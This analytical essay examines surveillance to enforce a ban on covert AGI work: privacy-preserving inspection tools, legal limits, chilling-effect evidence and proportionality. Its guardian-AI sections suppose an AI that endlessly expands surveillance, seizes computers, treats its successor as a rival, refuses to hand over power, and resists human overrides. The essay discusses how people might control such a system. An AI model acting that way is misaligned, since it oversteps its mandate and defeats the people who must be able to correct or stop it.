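Bostrom hoped that structured transparency would make surveillance harder to abuse. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) say a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces pre-agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. For example, the handler of a bomb-sniffing dog learns whether a bag is safe but nothing else about its contents.

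Ordinary methods of sharing information make this difficult for three reasons. Someone who receives a copy can usually do what they like with it. Sharing a useful fact often reveals others, as when a driver's licence shows a doorman your address as well as your age. And an overseer who inspects everything to prevent abuse could abuse that access. Trask and colleagues divide a solution into five components. The last column of the table applies each to a search for forbidden AI work on a home computer.

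| Component | What it provides | In a search of a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | Others can process information without seeing it | The scanner works on encrypted files, or on the owner's machine |
| Output privacy | The recipient can't work backwards from the result to the rest of the data | The inspector learns only whether the scanner found forbidden work |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the data came from | A digital signature shows that the files came from that computer |
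| Output verification | Others can check that the processing was correct | A proof shows that the scanner ran the agreed test |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee about how others will use the data | Nobody can change the test without keys from several independent bodies |

Cryptographers have tools for each component. Secure multi-party computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a result together without seeing each other's data. Some of the tools need heavy computation even for simple tasks, and in 2020 the field still lacked software for general use. An older proposal by Taipale (2004) would separate knowledge of behaviour from knowledge of identity. An inspector could learn that somebody was training a forbidden model, but would see only a pseudonym until there was good enough reason to reveal the name.

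Differential privacy, one of the best-known privacy tools, is poorly suited to enforcing the ban. It adds random noise to statistics so that the results reveal little about any one person. This could help an enforcer estimate how many people run AI models at home, but the noise would hide the information needed to find a single covert project.

Together, the other tools could let an inspector learn one fact about a computer and very little else. They could also reassure the owner by letting an outside auditor test whether the scanner looked for anything besides AI work, such as political writing, without publishing a description of forbidden methods that a covert builder could use. This would be a large improvement on Posner's proposal, which assured the public only that most data would go unread.

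But the tools can't make a search complete or accurate. A signature can prove that files came from a registered computer, but it can't reveal an unregistered one in the next room. An encrypted scanner makes the same mistakes as an ordinary one, and they can be harder to correct if investigators see too little to recognise them. The tools also can't ensure that a search has a good purpose. A government could use them to search for banned books. Trask and colleagues warn that someone could use them to manipulate people while keeping everyone's data perfectly encrypted, and they advise readers to always ask for whom an information flow is ideal.

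### Why the guardian might never have enough information

A guardian AI whose goal was to minimise the chance of a rival would have no reason to stop adding surveillance. It could never be certain that no covert project existed, and one more observation would nearly always lower the chance a little. Lack of time or money limits human inspectors, but it might not limit a guardian with vast resources.

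Suppose the chance of a rival is 1 per cent, and each additional measure halves it. After ten measures the chance is about 0.001 per cent, and an eleventh would still reduce it. The guardian has a reason to stop only if its goal counts intrusion as a harm. If it considered each measure as bad as a 0.01 per cent chance of a rival, it would stop after six, because the seventh would reduce the chance by only about 0.008 percentage points.

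A guardian AI could also go beyond surveillance, since confiscating computers, closing computer science departments or discouraging children from studying mathematics would each reduce the chance of a rival. Changing its goal from "no rival" to "no harm" would still leave it a reason to expand surveillance, because more information would lower the chance that it noticed a dangerous project too late.

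Human agencies can behave in a similar way. The Crooked Timber post *Posner forgets himself* (2005) criticises Posner for treating the Pentagon's move from foreign to domestic spying as evidence of gaps in the country's defences. It interprets the move as officials putting everyone under surveillance because they could. If each expansion of monitoring counts as proof that the previous level was inadequate, an agency can justify any amount of it. But an agency's budget, rivals for that budget and staff who object can limit how far it goes.

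Goertzel's nanny has several goals, so it is not a pure minimiser. Its inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose might stop it from putting cameras in every bedroom. The inhibition would protect unpopular minorities less, since most people might accept constant monitoring of a few tens of thousands of AI researchers. The nanny would also have to predict what people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and a wrong prediction could remove the protection without anyone noticing.

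### Possible limits

The simplest remedy is a fixed risk tolerance. The guardian would stop adding surveillance as soon as its best estimate of the chance of a dangerous rival fell below, for example, 0.03 per cent a year. If it were told to make sure the risk was below that level, it could always add more surveillance to become more certain. Its estimate would rest on guesses about covert projects that nobody has seen, and if it guessed too high, it would watch people for no reason. It would also need more surveillance to stay within the same tolerance as the hardware needed to build AGI decreased.

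A least-intrusive-means rule would require the guardian to use the mildest method that achieved its aim. It could not search a home if it could learn what it needed from a sales record. This would prevent a lot of unnecessary intrusion, but the rule would still permit cameras in homes if nothing else could meet the target. The designers would also need a way to compare intrusions, because a guardian that judged each measure separately might replace one house search with a thousand small checks that together revealed more.

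The designers could set a firmer boundary by barring the guardian from observing bedrooms, medical consultations or conversations with lawyers, whatever the risk. Covert builders would then have an obvious place to work. The designers could instead exempt any computer too weak to train or run a dangerous system, and let people use it in private however they liked. This exemption would add almost no risk at first, but as dangerous systems came to need less computing power, the guardian would have to withdraw it from one kind of machine after another or accept the risk.

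These rules can also conflict. The guardian might be able to meet its risk tolerance only by entering a protected space, so its designers would need to decide in advance which rule takes priority. They could keep the space off limits and accept that some rival might succeed, or let the guardian enter whenever it had no other way to meet its risk tolerance.

An expiry date, which Goertzel set at 200 years, would at least limit how long a mistake could last. At the earlier risk of 0.034 per cent a year, the chance of at least one successful rival in that time would be about 6.5 per cent. If people still didn't know how to create a good Singularity by then, he thought they could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up control. If they found the answer after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, which he thought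 would be tolerable because life under the nanny would be pleasant.

An expiry date on the guardian's power is weak protection if people extend it whenever the danger remains. It also works only if the guardian gives up power when the time comes. Goertzel's nanny AI must hand over to a more intelligent AI, but a guardian whose overriding goal was to prevent rivals might treat its successor as a rival.

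### Could anyone build a safe guardian?

All these limits assume that engineers can make a very capable AI follow them. According to the Alignment Forum's summary, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe guardian would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals would reliably stay good for humanity. A guardian has to understand what counts as harm, a rival, or an action people would oppose, and a subtle error in any of these could be disastrous in a machine with worldwide power. People who could solve these problems might not need a guardian to buy time.

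Goertzel replied that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping an AI's goals stable while it makes itself massively more intelligent. His proposed AI nanny would avoid this difficulty by changing itself only slowly. He also saw no reason for it to become selfish, because he attributed the corrupting effect of power to human psychology rather than to intelligent systems in general.

He conceded that nobody could specify the nanny's goals precisely. He wanted it to stay open to the possibility that it had misread them, but it could misread that instruction too. His optimism also depended on being able to give the nanny its goals explicitly. He wrote that the problem might be more serious for a system whose designers had only a weak understanding of its inner workings, which is closer to the situation with today's leading models. His reply shows that a guardian could be easier to build safely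 than a self-improving superintelligence, but not that it would be easy enough.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with others of similar strength, and that his nanny would have no such competitors unless someone got past its defences. This reply leaves a gap, because part of his case for the nanny's good behaviour assumes that the nanny succeeds at blocking rivals.

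Turchin relied on narrow AI to avoid the control problem, but a narrow system might not have enough of a lead over its rivals to make waiting safe. He thought a decisive advantage gained through narrow AI might last no more than a year. His AI Police would need wide surveillance to find dangerous research early and stop it, and could tolerate very little. He also saw that a world government that avoided advanced AI might fail to foresee later dangers, while one that adopted it would face new control problems. A guardian capable enough to watch people less closely is therefore one that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

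### Appeal and exit

A person wrongly convicted by a national court can usually appeal, and someone who dislikes a country's laws can sometimes leave, but nobody could move beyond the reach of a worldwide guardian. Goertzel's nanny would consider suggestions from thoughtful people but decide for itself whether they were right. He answered only "Oops" to his own scenario in which someone discovers a fatal flaw in the whole approach shortly after the launch, when it is too late to undo the mistake.

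When critics called the idea odious, he replied that government is odious too, and apparently necessary, and asked them for a less odious alternative that was still moderately realistic. The comparison with government is fair to a point, since governments also watch people and use force. But voters and courts can correct a government, and other countries survive if one government fails.

People could keep a way to overrule the guardian, but whoever controlled the override could rule the world. Goertzel thought the developers would be wise not to install a secret override, because others might capture and torture them for the password. He hoped an open, international and democratic project would make one less likely.

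Turchin's AI Police would avoid the problem of overruling a superhuman mind because a government would remain in charge, but that government might be the greater danger. He warned that a global totalitarian state could follow a successful takeover, that corrupt officials could use the system for their own profit, and that people fighting the state might resort to catastrophic terrorism. He also worried that the system would have a blind spot at its centre, which he considered a common fault of overcentralised systems. He tentatively suggested a decentralised network or "ubiquitous transparency" as a remedy. If transparency meant that everyone could watch everyone, including the police, abuse would be easier to notice, but people would lose most of the privacy that a less intrusive guardian was supposed to protect.

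A middle course is to divide the override among several independent bodies, as flow governance would. A majority could suspend the guardian or reverse a decision, but no single body could take control. The bodies would have to act quickly enough to stop a mistake, understand the guardian well enough to recognise one, and resist bribery and government pressure. The guardian would also have to let them overrule it, even when it calculated that being overruled would make a rival more likely.

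## What would such surveillance cost, and could it be justified?

The social harm from such surveillance may outweigh the money spent on equipment and inspectors. Bostrom put the hypothetical price of his freedom tags at $140 per person per year, but people who know they are being watched may also read less, trust each other less or move abroad. No country has enforced a ban on AGI, so the evidence about these harms comes from other kinds of surveillance.

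### Avoiding sensitive subjects

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency's (NSA) collection of internet data. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether the news made people avoid certain subjects on Wikipedia. He counted the monthly views of 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list, from January 2012 to August 2014.

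Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the news to 2.25 million afterwards, a drop of 19 per cent. Averages can hide a trend, so Penney fitted separate lines to the months before and after June 2013. Wars in Gaza distorted two of the months by sending readers to the article on Hamas, which had 1.2 million views in July 2014 and about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Excluding that article, views dropped suddenly by just under a quarter. They had been growing by about 41,000 a month before the drop, and they shrank by about 26,000 a month after it.

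Views of English Wikipedia also fell by about 15 per cent that June. Penney compared 30 of the articles that raters considered most sensitive with 23 articles about domestic security agencies from the same government list. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent and views of the others by 19 per cent. Subtracting the general decline leaves a fall of 11 percentage points for the sensitive articles and 4 for the others.

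Penney describes the second group's drop as statistically insignificant, but its p-value in his results table is 0.010, which is significant by the usual standard. After he corrected for autocorrelation, the tendency of one month's figure to resemble the last, only the sensitive articles showed a significant drop. Surveillance probably put some readers off, but its effect may have been less than half the headline figure.

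Penney had no comparison group of readers who hadn't heard the news, and he couldn't tell whether people read about the same subjects elsewhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall.

He also asked 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to get into trouble with the government for reading about each topic, and how likely they were to avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average rating was 1.95 for getting into trouble and 2.62 for avoiding the topic. People may therefore avoid lawful reading even when they don't expect to be punished for it.

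Web searches changed less. Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) used Google's figures for 282 search terms in eleven countries. It found that after the leaks, people searched less for terms that raters thought might get the searcher into trouble with the US government. Penney puts the drop at 5 per cent, and according to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, it lasted only a few months. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and objected to a news report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

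The situations in both studies resemble the fourth level of monitoring, where an enforcer scans cloud services, shared code and requests to AI assistants. Some avoidance would be intended under an AI ban, which is meant to discourage people from looking for better training methods. The harm would come from people also avoiding related subjects that were still legal, such as AI for medical diagnosis.

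### Informers and suspected scientists

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on unofficial informers who kept their ordinary jobs and reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s, about 1 per cent of the population were informers. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) measured how this surveillance affected people after German reunification.

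The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already poor or rebellious, so simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared counties on either side of district borders. The central government made almost all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how closely to watch its own territory, so neighbouring counties could have the same laws but very different numbers of informers. To exclude the influence of a county's own characteristics, they predicted its number of informers from the average for the rest of its district.

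The paper reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in the density of informers, equal to over a third of the average. Trust in strangers fell by 0.1 of a standard deviation. Monthly income was €84 lower, and people spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. Trust fell before incomes did, and differences in education explained much of the economic loss. A journal version followed in 2021.

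A loss of €84 a month is about €1,000 a year, several times what Bostrom's tags would cost. The comparison is crude because the Stasi served a dictatorship that imprisoned its opponents, and because the study compares more surveillance with less, not with none. But a ban would also depend on people reporting one another. Paying for tips about colleagues, or legally requiring people to report their neighbours, would bring the third level of monitoring closer to the Stasi's methods than any register of chips would, although reporting a serious crime is still very different from informing on a friend for their opinions.

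The China Initiative is a closer parallel to monitoring named researchers. The US Justice Department ran this programme against economic espionage from 2018 to 2022 and investigated many academics over undisclosed links with China. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. Scientists who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and there was no earlier survey for comparison. The pandemic had also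 increased hostility towards Asian Americans, so the China Initiative can't account for all of the fear.

Monitoring can also weaken enforcement. If it makes scientists move to a country outside the treaty, they take their knowledge beyond the enforcer's reach. Frightened researchers who stay might stop talking to inspectors, who depend on their tips.

### Publishing under American law

In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), Alex Mark of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher, a co-author of the draft treaty, examine which controls American courts would accept. They reach very different conclusions about licensing AI models than about classifying AI research.

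Under licensing, a developer would have to show that a model was safe before training or releasing it, much as drug companies must before selling a medicine. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow this. They doubt that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers a model's weights, because weights instruct a machine and people don't discuss the individual numbers.

They base this partly on a case from the 1990s, in which Daniel Bernstein challenged the government's demand that he get a licence before publishing his encryption program, Snuffle. The courts protected his source code, which people can read, because he used it to communicate academic ideas. But an appeal court declined to treat object code, the version written for machines, as speech. The case never reached the Supreme Court, so the law on software remains unsettled.

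Training algorithms are more like Bernstein's source code, since people write, teach and discuss them. Mark and Scher therefore expect the First Amendment to protect these algorithms, at least in academic work. That would be a problem for an enforcer worried about small actors, because they depend on better algorithms.

The US government could try to classify such algorithms, as it does nuclear weapon designs under the Atomic Energy Act. But forbidding publication is a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publishing the algorithms posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

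Extinction would be irreparable. The other two requirements are harder to meet, because a paper that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds harms nobody until someone else uses it to build something dangerous. A court might more readily suppress a complete recipe for building a superintelligence on a home computer, but by then the government would have let many of the earlier discoveries circulate.

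Prosecuting people after they publish secret information may force the government to reveal more of it at trial, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers internally. Internal discipline doesn't work against a lone researcher with no employer or security clearance.

Licensing would need a new law from Congress, because courts do not let agencies decide questions this important on their own. Mark and Scher also worry that American agencies make rules too slowly to keep up with AI.

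### Searches under American and European law

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits how closely the government may watch people. A search normally requires individualised suspicion, meaning facts that point to a particular person rather than to a large group that probably includes someone guilty. For a home or a private computer, police usually need a warrant based on probable cause. In the earlier screening example, only about one flagged person in a thousand was guilty, so a flag alone would fall far short of probable cause.

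The Supreme Court allows some searches without suspicion. Inspectors may enter closely regulated businesses under a suitable law, although in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Court counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Congress could try to add AI to that list. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Court struck down roadblocks where police checked every driver for drugs, but it said that a roadblock to stop an imminent terrorist attack would almost certainly be lawful. A government could argue that stopping a covert AGI project was just as urgent, but this argument would be much more convincing during a particular emergency than under a ban lasting decades.

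Homes have stronger protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that federal agents needed a warrant to point a thermal camera at a house to detect a cannabis grower's lamps. An enforcer looking for the heat of a hidden server would face the same rule. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court also required a warrant for a week of location records held by a phone company, and a year of someone's requests to an AI assistant would reveal much more.

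A scanner that reported only forbidden AI work might have a better chance of surviving a Fourth Amendment challenge. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court held that having a drug dog sniff around a lawfully stopped car was not a search, because the sniff could reveal only contraband. But in *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), it held that bringing a drug dog to someone's front door to sniff for drugs was a search. The comparison to drug dogs might therefore help an enforcer justify scanning a cloud company's machines, but it would be much weaker for a computer at home.

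Signing a treaty wouldn't remove these limits. Under the leading opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957), no international agreement can free the government from the Constitution. Secrecy might still protect an unlawful programme from lawsuits, because people need evidence of harm before they can sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that they would be monitored, and it did not count their fear of monitoring as an injury. Wikipedia's parent foundation also sued in 2015. A court dismissed that case for a similar reason, an appeal court revived it, and judges then ended it because a trial would have exposed state secrets.

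Europe is more open to such challenges, and also to some surveillance without individual suspicion. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, and governments may interfere with it only if the interference is lawful, has a legitimate aim, and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Big Brother Watch v. UK* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights applied this test to Britain's bulk interception of communications, another programme that Snowden had revealed.

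The court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to discover unknown threats. It treated the process as a series of steps, each more intrusive than the last:

- collecting and briefly storing messages;
- searching them automatically for selected terms;
- having an analyst read the results;
- keeping those results and sharing them with others.

At every step, the state must show that its actions are necessary and proportionate. An independent body must authorise the operation at the start, and others must supervise it and review it afterwards. Britain lost its case because a minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception, because the warrant applications didn't list the categories of search terms, and because analysts could search for a named person without prior internal approval.

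The table applies these cases to the six levels of monitoring. No court has ruled on an AI ban, so the entries are predictions.

| Level of monitoring | Fourth Amendment | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip makers and large data centres | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
| 2. Declared AI organisations | Probably lawful if courts accept AI as a closely regulated industry | Probably lawful with independent oversight |
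| 3. Named researchers | Voluntary interviews lawful; searches of homes and private devices need a warrant | Lawful only with evidence about each person |
| 4. Services that everyone uses | Reading private requests without a warrant probably unlawful | Possibly lawful with safeguards at every step |
| 5. All personal computers | Compulsory scanning probably unlawful; a lock that reports nothing may not be a search | Compulsory scanning probably unlawful |
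| 6. Continuous observation of people | Unlawful | Unlawful |

American law would probably stop general monitoring at the fourth level. European law would probably stop it at the fifth, partly because of *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). In that case, the European Court of Human Rights rejected a demand that Telegram help decrypt messages, because complying would have weakened encryption for every user, which the court considered disproportionate. A compulsory scanner on every computer would raise the same objection.

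### Is any intrusion proportionate to extinction?

Governments can amend constitutions and leave conventions. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may think they should, by the following argument:

1. An uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everyone.
2. Surveillance lowers the chance that somebody will build one.
3. An intrusion is proportionate if it prevents more harm than it causes.
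4. No intrusion is as harmful as human extinction.
5. So almost any intrusion that lowers the chance is proportionate.

Scher and colleagues start from similar stakes but don't draw this conclusion. They note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and they call such a risk unacceptable. They point out that nuclear regulators impose strict rules to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

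That 10 per cent covers the risk from AI development in general. A ban on large training runs would already remove much of that risk, and the part it removes can't also count in favour of cameras in people's homes. The argument also compares the intrusion with extinction, but the intrusion would only change the probability of extinction, so whether it is proportionate depends on the size of that change.

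Nobody has measured how much each level of monitoring would lower the risk. Scher ranks the 28 mechanisms in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* by priority, but only by informally weighing drawbacks such as lost privacy against likely effectiveness. The earlier example with 30,000 capable people can still show how the gains would shrink. Its assumptions were 90 attempts in thirty years, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. A further assumption here is that a successful project has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction.

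| Share of attempts intercepted | Chance of a success in 30 years | Chance of extinction | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 5.9% | – |
| 65% | 27% | 2.7% | 3.2 points |
| 90% | 8.6% | 0.86% | 1.8 points |
| 98.9% | 0.99% | 0.10% | 0.76 points |
| 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.09 points |

The last step lowers the chance of extinction by only 0.09 percentage points, but for eight billion people, that equals saving about seven million lives on average. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't refute the argument, and someone who accepted all these assumptions could justify a great deal of surveillance.

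The case for such surveillance would be even stronger if 30 million people could build AGI at home. Raising the interception rate from 99.9 to 99.999 per cent would then reduce the chance of extinction by almost 6 percentage points. The most intrusive levels of surveillance would bring the largest benefits if home computers were enough to build a dangerous system, and very little benefit if it still needed a data centre.

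These figures depend on guesses, and surveillance may also raise the risk. If a new level of monitoring caught one more attempt in a hundred but scared off informants who would have exposed just as many, the benefit would disappear. The studies of the Stasi and the China Initiative make this plausible, though neither measured how willing people were to report a crime.

### Would something milder work?

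An intrusion can do more good than harm and still be unjustified if a milder measure would work as well. Before searching researchers' homes, a government could register chips and buy back small clusters. It could offer researchers other work before monitoring their laptops. If home computers had to be controlled, it could lock them instead of scanning every file.

Until tests show that a small cluster can train or run a dangerous AI system, the milder measures are enough, and a government has no good reason to monitor every computer. It could publish those tests and require a new vote before each increase in surveillance.

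Waiting for such tests may leave too little time to build the system, as Bostrom fears, but building it in advance risks turnkey totalitarianism. For AGI, the choice depends on how suddenly the hardware requirements could fall. Steady improvement in algorithms would leave time to vote on the system and build it, but a brain-like method of the kind Byrnes expects might not.

Comparing measures in this way works only if someone has first decided how much risk to accept, because even the harshest measure leaves some risk.

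### A catastrophe of its own

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting totalitarian world government would itself be an existential catastrophe. He suggests that an eternity under one would be worse than extinction.

Past totalitarian regimes did not last, and Caplan thinks this had little to do with popular revolt. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, founding dictators died and later leaders no longer believed in the system enough to maintain it. They could also see that freer countries were richer. In a future regime, better surveillance and loyalty tests could keep doubters out of power, and longer lifespans could postpone the succession. A world government would leave no freer country for comparison. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a regime would arise within the next thousand years and then last for at least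 a thousand more.

He also warned that people might create a world government to protect themselves from some other catastrophe. Turchin's AI Police, which would start with a world takeover, and Goertzel's AI Nanny both fit this worry closely.

If totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction, the stakes are comparable on both sides, so their size no longer settles the argument. In the table's last step, extra surveillance reduced the chance of extinction by 0.09 percentage points over thirty years. A system that added a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanent tyranny in that time would cancel the benefit. Spread evenly over time, Caplan's 5 per cent is about 0.15 per cent every thirty years, so raising his figure by about three-fifths would be enough to cancel it. Caplan called his estimate a guess, and it was for a world without an AI ban.

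In the example with 30 million capable people, the same increase would be tiny compared with the benefit of almost 6 points. Someone who believes that anyone could build a superintelligence at home might accept the risk of tyranny, but for those who doubt this, surveillance would mean taking a real political risk to prevent something that may be impossible.

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they expect less of that risk than on the present course. Advanced AI could give its owners powerful tools for propaganda, mass surveillance and police-state oppression. A government with such tools might need the loyalty of far fewer soldiers and officials, whose refusal to obey has often limited dictators. A ban that prevented those tools could make Caplan's catastrophe less likely.

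This reply is plausible for their draft treaty. Its inspectors would mostly watch chips, companies and a limited number of researchers, and a dictator would learn little about ordinary citizens from this. States would stay separate and check each other's compliance, so the treaty would not create the single government that Caplan feared. But the draft gives the United States and China the leading role, and if the two agreed to abuse their power, other countries would struggle to resist.

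The reply is much weaker for the higher levels of surveillance. A dictator would already want a system that scans private messages or records people at home. Present-day AI can search much of what such a system collects, and the treaty would leave existing models in use. Scher and colleagues compare the two courses only in general terms, without estimating either risk, and their comparison can't justify forms of surveillance that their own treaty avoids.

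### Rights against surveillance

Weighing the harms of surveillance against its benefits assumes that large enough benefits can justify it. Many people think rights can't be outweighed this way. A student who has done nothing suspicious can object to a search even if searching everyone would save lives on average, because the government would be using her to reassure other people. Bostrom's example of jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter is an extreme case of the same problem.

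Surveillance can also harm people who are never searched or punished. The legal scholar Neil Richards, whom Penney cites, defends "intellectual privacy", the freedom to read, think and communicate without being watched, and considers it essential to self-government. People need room to consider unpopular ideas before defending them in public. Citizens would have to debate the ban itself, and its critics would often be the AI researchers watched most closely.

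Another objection is that anyone whom officials can watch at any moment depends on those officials' goodwill, even if the officials never abuse their power. Structured transparency would reduce that dependence but not end it, since somebody could still change the rules.

The best argument for such surveillance is that other people have rights too, including the right not to be killed by a stranger's experiment. A covert AGI builder who risks everyone's life does so without their consent, and preventing such risks is an ordinary duty of government. Governments already require licences for explosives and dangerous pathogens without waiting for someone to misuse them.

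Many philosophers who take rights seriously allow exceptions when the alternative is disastrous enough. Robert Nozick, one of the strictest defenders of individual rights, left open in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether a government may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", which would surely include human extinction.

The risk of a disaster can justify surveillance only if the disaster is reasonably likely and the intrusion helps prevent it. Otherwise, anyone who could imagine a terrible outcome could justify setting aside everyone's rights. A general worry that small-scale AGI might one day be possible seems too weak a justification. A successful demonstration on a home computer would be much stronger evidence.

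The comparison with explosives also justifies some levels of surveillance more easily than others. A company that trains large models, or a researcher who chooses to work on restricted subjects, takes on a special risk and can reasonably be asked to accept inspections. Monitoring the owner of an ordinary laptop, who has taken on no such risk, would be much harder to justify, because it would require claiming that everyone who owns a computer is dangerous enough to watch.

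Even if the surveillance were justified, the government would owe compensation and a prompt appeal to the people it wrongly investigated. It would also have to spread the burden fairly, unlike the China Initiative, in which suspicion fell mostly on scientists of Chinese descent.
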